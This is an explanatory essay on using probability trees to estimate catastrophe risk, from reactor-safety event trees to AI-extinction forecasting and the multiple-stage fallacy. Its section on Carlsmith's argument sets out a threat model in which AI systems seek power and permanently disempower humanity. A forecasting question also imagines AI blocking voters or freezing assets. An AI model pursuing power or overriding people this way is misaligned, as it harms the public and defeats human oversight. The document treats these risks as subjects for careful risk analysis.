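# Scenario trees for estimating the probability of catastrophe: conditional probabilities, correlated branches and overlapping risks

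## Background: probability trees and the rules for combining them

A scenario tree is a diagram that splits the future into branches at uncertain events. It starts from a single point, usually the present, and divides at the first uncertain event, say into "war" and "no war". Each branch divides again at the next event, until every path (one complete sequence of branches) reaches an end point. Each branch has a probability that is conditional on the branches that lead to it. Forecasters use such trees to estimate the probability of an outcome that they find hard to judge directly, such as a global catastrophe within the century. They assign a probability to each branch, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in the outcome.

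Frequent events don't need a tree because we can count them. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, so about 50,000 people died that year. Counting doesn't work for events without precedent. In the 1970s, about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) therefore had to estimate the risk. Its basic idea was to break a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, probably nobody has ever seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone can calculate the chance by multiplying fifty 0.5s together, which gives about one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

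The coin is an easy example because everyone agrees on the 0.5 and one flip doesn't affect the next. A forecaster who splits a catastrophe into stages usually has neither advantage. The main alternative, extrapolating from past events, also has limits. In an example from the NRC study, a river's highest known flood reached 35 feet above normal. An engineer can reasonably extrapolate to a 40-foot flood, but perhaps not to a 50-foot one.

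Trees are also useful in scenario planning, in which an organisation imagines several futures and prepares for each. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, nobody can prepare for every scenario, and numerical forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have argued for combining scenario planning with forecasting, using clusters of nearer-term questions whose answers would show early which future is coming.

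### Conditional probability and independence

The probability of an event A is written P(A). The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A on the supposition that B occurs. Formally, as long as B has some chance of happening,

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Estimating a conditional probability means supposing that the condition holds, even if it is unlikely. For example, a forecaster can think war unlikely and still give catastrophe a 5% chance if war happens. The probability of catastrophe given war is also not the same as the probability that there was a war given that a catastrophe happened, and the two can differ tenfold.

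Two events are independent if learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(A|B) = P(A). P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B) if and only if the events are independent. Coin flips are independent, but most events in a forecast of catastrophe are not, or at least nobody has shown that they are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that the assumption rarely has a justification.

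### The chain rule for one path

Trees do not need independence. Rearranging the definition above gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treat "A and B" as a single event, apply the same step to it and a third event C, and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The rule holds for any events and any number of stages, as long as each factor is conditional on everything earlier in the path. The third factor, for example, is the probability of C in a world where A and B have already happened, and that world may be quite different from today's.

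*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a three-stage example that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for harm from AI. Its factors are the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. The last factor can be conditioned on misuse alone because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist, so misuse implies existence. When a stage does not imply the ones before it, the forecaster has to condition the next probability on all the earlier stages.

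### The law of total probability across paths

Adding the probabilities of branches at a split requires the branches to be mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of them can occur together. If the branches are also exhaustive, meaning that at least one of them must occur, then exactly one occurs and their probabilities sum to 100%.

"War" and "no war" are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, as any event and its negation are. The branches "war between the United States and China", "war between the United States and Russia" and "no war" are neither. Both wars could happen, so the branches are not exclusive. A war between India and China has no branch, so they are not exhaustive.

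Suppose that B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> and so on up to B<sub>n</sub> are exclusive and exhaustive, and call the outcome of interest U. The law of total probability is then

P(U) = P(B<sub>1</sub>) × P(U|B<sub>1</sub>) + P(B<sub>2</sub>) × P(U|B<sub>2</sub>) + … + P(B<sub>n</sub>) × P(U|B<sub>n</sub>).

Each term is the chain rule applied to one path. The sum is correct because whenever U happens, exactly one of the B's happens too, so every case is counted once. P(U) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them, which provides a quick check on estimates. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance with war, a 0.5% chance without war and an 8% chance overall has made a mistake, because 8% is higher than both conditional probabilities.

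### A small tree, worked through

A simple tree might have two events, a great-power war and a catastrophe. The war has a probability of 10%. The catastrophe has a probability of 5% if there is a war and 0.5% if there is none. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Path | Multiplication | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| War, then catastrophe | 10% × 5% | 0.50% |
| War, no catastrophe | 10% × 95% | 9.50% |
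| No war, catastrophe | 90% × 0.5% | 0.45% |
| No war, no catastrophe | 90% × 99.5% | 89.55% |

The probabilities of the four paths sum to 100%, as they should. Two of the paths end in catastrophe, with a combined probability of 0.95%. The path through war contributes 0.50 percentage points of that, or 53%, which is also the probability that there was a war given that a catastrophe occurred.

Catastrophe is one-tenth as likely in the peaceful branch as in the war branch, but peace is nine times as likely as war, so the two branches contribute almost equally to the total risk. A forecaster who considered only the war branch would estimate 0.5% and miss almost half of the risk. No single input dominates the total. Doubling the probability of war to 20% raises it to 1.4%, and so does doubling the chance of catastrophe without war from 0.5% to 1%, although people are likely to spend far more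 time arguing about the war.

### Four kinds of diagram

Several diagrams go by similar names, and analysts often use them together. The scenario tree is closest to the **event tree**, which starts from an initiating event and works forward. Lambert, an engineer who had worked on the Reactor Safety Study, gives a simple example in the thesis *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975). The tree starts with a pipe break in a reactor's cooling loop, then branches on whether electric power is available, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the sprays remove radioactive material from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no questions could produce sixteen paths, but Lambert's tree has only seven, partly because none of the safety systems can run without electric power. The branch for a loss of power therefore leads directly to a very large release,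 and the conditional probability that the emergency cooling fails, given that loss, is 1.

An analyst builds a **fault tree** in the opposite direction, starting with a failure, the "top event", and tracing it back to possible causes through logical gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must be present. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, use the example of a gas leak alarm with two detectors and a computer that shuts the valves. The computer sends no signal if it breaks down OR if the leak goes undetected, and the leak goes undetected only if the first detector AND the second fail. Suppose each detector fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, a condition Andrews and Lunt also set for multiplying the probabilities, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. But if dust disables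 both detectors at once, the true figure could be close to one in ten.

A fault tree can supply the probability for a branch of an event tree. If the branch is "emergency cooling fails", for example, the probability comes from a fault tree for the cooling system. Safety engineers also combine the two trees in a bow-tie diagram, with the causes of a critical event on the left and its consequences on the right.

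A **Bayesian network** is a graph in which each node stands for an event or a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, one for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the risk of a cyber attack that uses AI depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. The war example would need two nodes, one arrow and the same three numbers as before.

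A full tree of ten yes-or-no events has 1,024 paths. If each event depends directly on at most two others, a network needs no more than forty numbers, because it records only the direct dependences. But the table for each node grows exponentially with the number of arrows leading into it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network cannot contain feedback loops, which makes processes such as an arms race awkward to represent. They found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk.

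The forecaster's **conditional tree** is the most recent of the four. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, define it as a simplified Bayesian network. The tree ends in the ultimate question, which in their study is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The indicators that precede it are earlier events whose outcomes would change the forecast. Each connection has a multiplying factor instead of a probability. In their made-up medical example, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the chance of infection, and then learning that the same person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so it ends up at 1.75 times its starting value. The links need not be causal, so an indicator may be worth watching even if it is only a symptom of danger.

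This tool differs from an event tree, though the two look alike on paper. With an event tree, an analyst computes the probability of the outcome from the branches. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three forecasters with strong track records, who first gave their probability of extinction and then looked for events that would change it. By default, each interview followed one plausible path of growing warning signs rather than covering every route. The resulting tree can show what would change a forecaster's mind, but its branches do not add up to a total probability. Interviewees learned the basics of the method in about ten minutes.

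### Origins in reactor safety

The idea of multiplying probabilities along a chain of failures is older than the tree diagrams. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's plutonium works in Hanford, Washington, proposed to study each event in the chain leading to a disaster and then combine the results. Eight months later the company realized that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and Farmer, at Britain's atomic energy agency, described reactor accidents with event trees. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, combined the two methods between 1972 and 1975.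 His team had planned to use only fault trees, but found them poor at defining sequences in which several safety systems interact. Combining the paths, the team estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Harsh criticism led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to disavow the executive summary, and the study regained its standing only after a major reactor accident, according to the NRC's historical note *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

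Multiplying along a path and adding across paths can both produce errors that the arithmetic doesn't reveal. Multiplying gives too low a figure if the events tend to occur together because they share a cause, and the forecaster uses each event's ordinary probability instead of its probability given all the earlier events, as the chain rule requires. Rasmussen's team had seen similarly low figures in earlier reliability estimates, which put failures of engineered systems far below what experience showed. Adding gives too high a figure if two branches overlap and the same catastrophe is counted twice, and too low a figure if some route to the outcome has no branch. The NRC study screened thousands of accident paths but conceded that there was no way to prove the list complete.

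## Choosing the outcome, the branches and their order

The rules of probability apply once somebody has built a tree, but they don't determine which events belong in it, how to word them or how to order them. Careful people can make these choices differently and reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The study of extinction from AI by McCaslin and colleagues is a useful guide to building a tree, because most of what they did applies to any scenario tree.

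### The ultimate question

The war example in the last section gave a 0.95% chance of catastrophe without setting a date or defining catastrophe. Two forecasters could fill in the same tree, one with a million deaths by 2100 in mind and the other with human extinction by 2050, and their numbers would not be comparable. An ultimate question needs a date, a threshold and, if the cause matters, a rule for deciding what the cause was.

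McCaslin and colleagues took their definition of extinction caused by AI from an earlier forecasting tournament. The world's population had to fall below 5,000 at some point before 2100, so a few survivors would not rule out extinction. AI also had to be a direct or proximate cause. This condition covered any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. A pandemic that people started deliberately would therefore meet the condition if they could hardly have done it without recent help from AI.

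Defining the outcome comes first because an indicator is informative only about a particular outcome. For example, the average global temperature in 2040 is a good indicator of whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100, but a poor one for most other questions about 2100.

### Finding indicators

Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour. After the opening estimate, the interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by an early date and would raise the probability of extinction a lot. The interviewer read the list back, and the interviewee picked the best event, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They repeated this for two later dates. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

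Interviewees had to judge each event at least 10% likely. This probability could be conditional on the earlier events in the tree, so a path of three events that each just met the rule would have a probability of 0.1%. The rule was meant to exclude alarming events that will almost certainly never happen. It only partly worked, since interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The interviewers also forgot to ask how likely each event was, and later regretted it.

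Different interviewees, or the same ones looking for reassuring events instead of warning signs, would probably also have produced quite different trees. The researchers found the 21 experts through their funders and their own networks, and 13 of the experts put the probability of extinction from AI above 10%. The researchers added three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) who thought the risk was lower. If someone started with a very high estimate, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead of warning signs.

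People also divide up the same subject in different ways. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Rajashree Agrawal and a co-author give the example of two questions about two crises. One person may think the questions are redundant, because both depend on how competent institutions are. Another may think that governments could do well in one crisis and badly in the other, and want both questions. Agrawal and the co-author suggest that each person put probabilities on the other's tree, which would show whether the two disagree about the numbers or about which events matter.

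### Wording and order

Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to use as forecasting questions. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030", for example, needs a test of what counts as major. (Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally.) A team of question writers drafted several versions of each idea. They looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" although the event the interviewee had in mind had not happened, or "no" although it had. They also moved thresholds and dropped conditions when one answer looked nearly certain, because forecasters learn little from an answer they already expect.

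One idea was that AI systems might shut many people out of ordinary life. The finished question resolves "yes" if any of five conditions is met by 2030. One is that AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another covers freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

This precision can change what forecasters are predicting. One expert proposed the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category that the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined. The resulting question was whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. Anyone can check the answer, but forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's confidence as well as the technology.

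An indicator also must not overlap with the definition of the outcome. "Extinction happens and the stock market falls first" would be extremely informative about extinction but useless as a warning. Agrawal and her co-author exclude such indicators.

Under the chain rule, the branches can go in any order. The probability of war times the probability of catastrophe given war equals the probability of catastrophe times the probability of war given catastrophe. But a tree that runs forward in time is easier to update, because forecasters will learn the answers in the order the events happen. McCaslin and colleagues started with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but found that these dates didn't suit interviewees who expected fast progress in AI, so they let people choose their own. They always worked from the earliest date to the latest, and suspect that starting from the latest would have brought up different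 events.

### Value of information

By this point the team had 75 questions, far too many for one tree. To shorten the list, they needed a measure of how much a forecaster would learn from each answer. They called this measure the value of information.

Before the answer to an indicator question c is known, the forecast of the ultimate question is P(U). Afterwards it is either P(U|c) or P(U|not c). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

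D(q‖p) = q × log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) + (1 − q) × log<sub>2</sub>((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the two probabilities move apart. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI(c) = P(c) × D(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c)‖P(U)).

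In the war example, c is the war and P(U) is 0.95%.

| Answer | Probability | New forecast of catastrophe | Divergence in bits | Probability × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 5% | 0.06258 | 0.00626 |
| No war | 90% | 0.5% | 0.00188 | 0.00169 |

The value of information is the sum of the last column, 0.00795 bits. That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value any question could have for the same forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. The maximum is

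−P(U) × log<sub>2</sub> P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log<sub>2</sub>(1 − P(U)),

or 0.0775 bits here. Knowing whether there will be a war would therefore remove about 10% of the uncertainty about catastrophe, on average. The phrase "on average" matters because if war did break out, the forecaster would become *less* certain about catastrophe, with a forecast of 5% instead of 0.95%.

An event that would greatly raise the probability of catastrophe can be less informative than a likelier event with a smaller effect. Suppose another event has a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the probability of catastrophe to 50%. That is a 53-fold increase, compared with about fivefold for the war, but the event's value of information is only about 0.0024 bits, less than a third of the war's. This is because the event will almost certainly not happen, and its absence would barely change the estimate. A rule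 such as the 10% minimum is meant to address this problem.

The formula needs coherent inputs. The survey asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), from which P(U|not c) follows by the law of total probability. P(c) × P(U|c) can't exceed P(U), because it covers only one of the paths to U. For example, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% and an indicator at 20% can't put extinction given the indicator above 0.5%. The survey software checked for violations and asked people to revise their answers. Agrawal and her co-author are more tolerant of inconsistency. They give the example of someone who starts with 10% for U, thinks through an indicator and finds that the conditional estimates imply 13%, and they treat the change as a sign that the indicator was worth thinking about.

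### Pruning, and what it achieved

Eight superforecasters who thought extinction from AI unlikely spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Five collaborators stood in for the worried experts, whose views they knew well. The researchers then picked 13 questions for the main survey, eleven from the interviews and two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. Most had scored well with one of the groups or divided the two, but the researchers also picked two at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half.

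These two random picks were a check on the screening. One was about AI systems buying goods and services by themselves. The superforecasters again found it almost worthless, but the experts rated it second among the questions for 2030. The stand-ins' scores correlated only weakly with those of the experts they represented, so the screening may well have thrown out good questions.

In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. A later survey added two interview questions and eight popular ones from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, bringing the totals to 13 interview questions and 10 from the platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving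 later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The absolute values were small. The answer to the best question would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the answer to the best platform question would remove 0.28%. The best question concerned an AI system that unintentionally kills more than a million people, followed by an ineffective response.

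The comparison also favored the interviews. The superforecasters had already helped pick the most informative of the 75 questions, while the researchers chose the platform questions by how many users they had. People write questions for those sites because the answers interest them, usually not because the answers bear on extinction by 2100.

One person's answer can also dominate an average of eight. The most informative question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, scored 3.55% of the maximum. One superforecaster gave that event a probability of 0.5%, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's estimated extinction risk therefore came from cases in which the event happens, and the question scored 25% on their answers. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Without this question, the remaining interview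 questions for 2030 still average about 0.8%, compared with about 0.1% for the platform questions, so the interview questions' advantage does not depend on one person's answer.

A bigger limitation is that all of these scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds. The first questions resolve in 2030, so nobody can compare the expected changes with the real ones until then. The study also took a long time, from May 2022 to October 2023, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

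A tree needs probabilities for combinations of indicators as well as a score for each indicator. The four top questions have sixteen possible combinations of "yes" and "no" answers. Seven superforecasters gave each combination a probability, with the sixteen summing to 100%, and estimated the probability of extinction if it occurred. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey at least seven months earlier. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates and the other five had not changed theirs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increase came from news in the intervening months or from thinking through sixteen scenarios.

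### A disputed tree: nuclear war and London

In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, people in London were wondering whether to leave. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) combined the estimates of eight forecasters into a tree with four stages. The group put the probability of a NATO-Russia nuclear exchange that killed at least one person at 0.067% in the next month, or about 0.8% a year. Given such an exchange, London had an 18% chance of being hit. Given a hit, there was a 25% chance that a well-informed person would not have left in time, and anyone still there had a 78% chance of dying.

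The product is about 0.0024%, or about 1 in 42,000, for one month in London. The group reported this as 24 micromorts, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, the expected loss is about ten hours of life. The group did not recommend leaving.

The forecasters disagreed about which stages to use. Some wanted to start with a direct military confrontation between Russia and NATO and then ask whether it would turn nuclear. Others wanted to split the escalation from a first nuclear strike to an attack on London into several steps. Scoblic, a researcher on nuclear strategy who had worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms treaty, began a detailed critique with the first of these points.

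He objected that nobody has ever fought a war between nuclear powers with nuclear weapons, so the first stage was about as hard to forecast as the final outcome. Splitting a problem helps only if the parts are easier. Conventional fighting would almost certainly come first (he put this at 95%), and forecasters can learn something from NATO and Russia's long history of coming close to it and stepping back. Adding conventional fighting as a stage also shows that Londoners would probably get a warning.

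| Stage | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war between NATO and Russia, per year | no such stage | 5% |
| Nuclear war, given conventional war | no such stage | 25% |
| Nuclear exchange, per month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| No escape beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Death, given all of the above | 78% | 78% |
| Death in the next month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

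His total is about 370 micromorts, roughly fifteen times the group's. Most of that difference comes from the later stages, which account for a factor of ten. The added stage led to a monthly probability of nuclear war only about 1.5 times as high. Scoblic argued that an 18% chance for London implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war, once begun, would stop short of the city. Strategists have debated since the start of the Cold War whether anyone could control such a war, and he thought 50% would be a reasonable starting point before settling on 65%.

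His tree also has a gap, because it leaves out nuclear wars that start without conventional fighting, for example after a false alarm. He estimated that 95% of nuclear wars would follow conventional fighting, so including the other 5% would raise his yearly figure only from 1.25% to about 1.3%. The gap would matter more if the 95% were much too high.

Two of the forecasters replied that one of the two main sources of the difference was the chance of escape, where they and Scoblic had estimated the probability of different events. They were writing for readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave, while Scoblic had imagined people trying to get out after nuclear war had begun. He found the wording confusing, and agreed that people who left earlier would have a better chance. The same thing had happened at the final stage, which he first took to mean an attack with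 one small "tactical" weapon. He thought that would kill about 8% of people in central London, and accepted 78% once the group explained that it had larger attacks in mind too.

The other source of difference was an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The forecasters said that averaging the underlying opinions in a better way would give 0.13%, and Scoblic agreed that this would lower his figure somewhat.

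The forecasters and Scoblic disagreed more deeply about what to assume in the absence of evidence. The forecasters listed four possible outcomes of a first nuclear strike: an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. With no evidence to separate them, each would get 25%. Scoblic answered that the list could just as well include containment on one battlefield, in one region, in all of Ukraine and so on. With seven outcomes, the same reasoning gives London 14%, though nobody has learned anything new about the war. Scoblic has the stronger argument, because equal shares depend entirely on how the branches are drawn and so can't provide a neutral starting point.

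In October, with Russia losing ground, Samotsvety (2022) published a new tree with a different first stage. They estimated a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. If it did, they put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within another month at 2.5%, and if that happened, the chance of London being hit within a month after the first bomb outside Ukraine at 14%. The product is about 0.02%. The comparable figure from March is 0.012%, since both are probabilities of a strike on London rather than of a person's death.

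The same forecasters also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October. They gave 0.066%, over three times the product of the tree's probabilities. The direct estimate should have been lower, since it covered only one month, while the tree allowed up to three for the whole sequence. The tree omits the path on which Russia doesn't use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine but London is hit anyway, which could explain part of the gap. However, the forecasters had put the probability of a strike on London in October, given no nuclear use in Ukraine, at 0.006%. Adding this path brings the total to only about 0.025%, so most of the gap remains. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events this unlikely and trusted the product more.

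The October post also shows how easy it is to misstate a branch probability's condition and period. Samotsvety quoted Scoblic's 5% as the monthly chance of a deadly nuclear exchange, when it was his yearly chance of a conventional war. Samotsvety therefore credited him with a 3.2% monthly chance of a strike on London, but his numbers give about 0.07%.

### How detailed a tree should be

An argument like the one over London's extra stage arose at a workshop on AI risk that Jackson and colleagues describe. Twenty-two experts discussed how finely to divide the route from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and did not agree. More stages describe events more closely, but each needs an estimate, often with little evidence behind it. Going from five parameters to ten also raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Participants worried that fine detail would make weak estimates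 look accurate. Scoblic's test, that a new stage is worth adding if people know more about it than about the stage it replaces, seems sensible here.

Modelers can work out only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so their totals are often closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. Such a total can help to compare safety measures, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. The trees also tend to leave out how defenders respond to an attack and how attackers then change their methods. One proposal at the workshop was to build several models with different structures. Two models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the same safety measure first, and that ranking is often what a decision-maker needs.

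### Language models as tree builders

Interviews, question writing and repeated surveys are slow, and language models can now do much of this work. Agrawal and her co-author trained a version of GPT-3.5 to write indicator questions and compared its questions with ones people wrote at a small event in 2023. Judges who didn't know which were which found the model's questions more informative on average.

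Wording questions about near-term events is largely a solved problem. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models with web access draft 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and check them for ambiguity and difficulty, which left 1,499. From a sample that a human expert checked, they estimate that about 4% were impossible to resolve properly, compared with about 8% of the human-written questions on Metaculus. However, all the questions resolved within three months, and writing indicators for 2050 is much harder.

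The same team tested whether splitting questions improves forecasts. For 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions, and another model researched and forecast them. A final model received these results before answering the main question. The average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). The improvement held in 94% of random resamplings of the data, but the subquestions also brought in extra research, some of it two days newer, which may explain part of the gain. The final model could also ignore the subforecasts and did not have to multiply them together.

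Choosing which questions to ask is harder. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each one, the model had to write a second question that would resolve within a 30-day window and whose answer would change people's beliefs about the main question. *CruxBench* then used the divergence formula above to compare the main question's market price in the 24 hours before the second question's answer became known with its price in the 24 hours after. Nobody can observe the value of information of a single question, because only one of its two possible answers happens. But the average divergence over many questions is an unbiased estimate of their average value of information.

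More capable models wrote more informative questions (the correlation with general capability was 0.90). But even the three strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. The test may slightly underrate them. If traders gradually work out the answer during the month, most of the price change comes before the final 24 hours and doesn't count toward the model's score, even though the question was good when the model wrote it.

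Language models can also supply the probabilities. Some researchers on AI risk already use them in place of scarce human experts, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to have AI systems estimate the danger from AI systems. In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) automates the whole process with a system that reads a research paper, drafts questions and discards about 95% of them. For the most important of the rest, it picks four component events, writes a formula for combining them and forecasts each component separately. It also forecasts the main question directly. The combined figure sometimes differed considerably from the direct one, often because the components depended on each other in ways that the formula did not include.

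## Multiplying along one path: the dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy

Many published estimates multiply the probabilities of the stages along a single path to catastrophe. Adding a stage can never raise the product, so estimates with many stages tend to be low. Critics think such estimates make a mistake, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. One of their main targets is an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

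### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, model fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. Because power helps with almost any objective, he worried that such systems would seek it if their objectives were wrong.

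| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
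| Damage: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 20% chance that incentives would be weak came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same jobs without planning. On difficulty, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any conditions. He was less sure about a system that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and he expected testing to reveal many problems before release. The figure for damage is higher because, by that point in the path, people can build dangerous systems that are tempting to use. But a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he thought humanity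 might still recover control after a disaster of that size.

Carlsmith put little trust in the overall probability. It ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplication easily produces a range this wide. Six stages multiply to about 0.1% if each has a probability of 32%, and to about 40% if each has a probability of 86%.

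By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the numbers in the table reflect what he thought in 2021. As of late 2026, the premises about feasibility and incentives look close to settled. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the best models outperform the best people in parts of mathematics and programming. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that some prominent people think AI with general human-level abilities is already here, though it has yet to transform the economy. Whether today's systems fully meet Carlsmith's definition is still debatable.

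Setting feasibility and incentives to 100% and leaving the other four numbers alone gives 9.9%, but those four should change too. When Carlsmith put difficulty at 40%, he took into account that 50 years is a long time for safety research to make progress, and systems that arrive in the 2020s leave much less time. Evidence from the behavior of real AI agents should also move the later numbers, up or down.

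### Silver's six stages

The best-known example of the alleged fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, describes how Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

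Arbital concedes that a low forecast in August was not necessarily wrong. The bigger problem is the probability that the stages implied later. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and two more at 50% each would give him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI who gave the fallacy its name, concluded that people should not estimate probabilities this way at all, calling it "a doomed methodology".

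Silver's own forecasts rose faster than his stages implied. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) lists them as 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so at least four stages remained. Four stages at 50% each give a probability of 6%, about half of what Silver was giving Trump by then. In August, he could have allowed for the possibility that surviving the early stages would make the later ones easier.

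### Updating on earlier stages

People who know that each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages can still update too little, because supposing that Trump has won four times changes their minds less than watching him do it.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster in August 2015 sees a 10% chance that Trump is much stronger than he looks and would pass each stage with 95% probability, and a 90% chance that he is a passing fad with a 45% chance at each stage. His overall chance of passing the free-for-all is then 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. But each success makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate, so his chance of passing the next stage rises.

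| Stage | Chance of passing, given earlier successes | Running product | Running product at 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 55% | 27% | 25% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 62% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | 71% | 12% | 6.3% |
| Delegates | 79% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Endgame | 86% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

The total is five times as high, although both forecasters started at 50%. After four successes, this forecaster gives Trump a 68% chance of winning the nomination, close to the markets' 75%.

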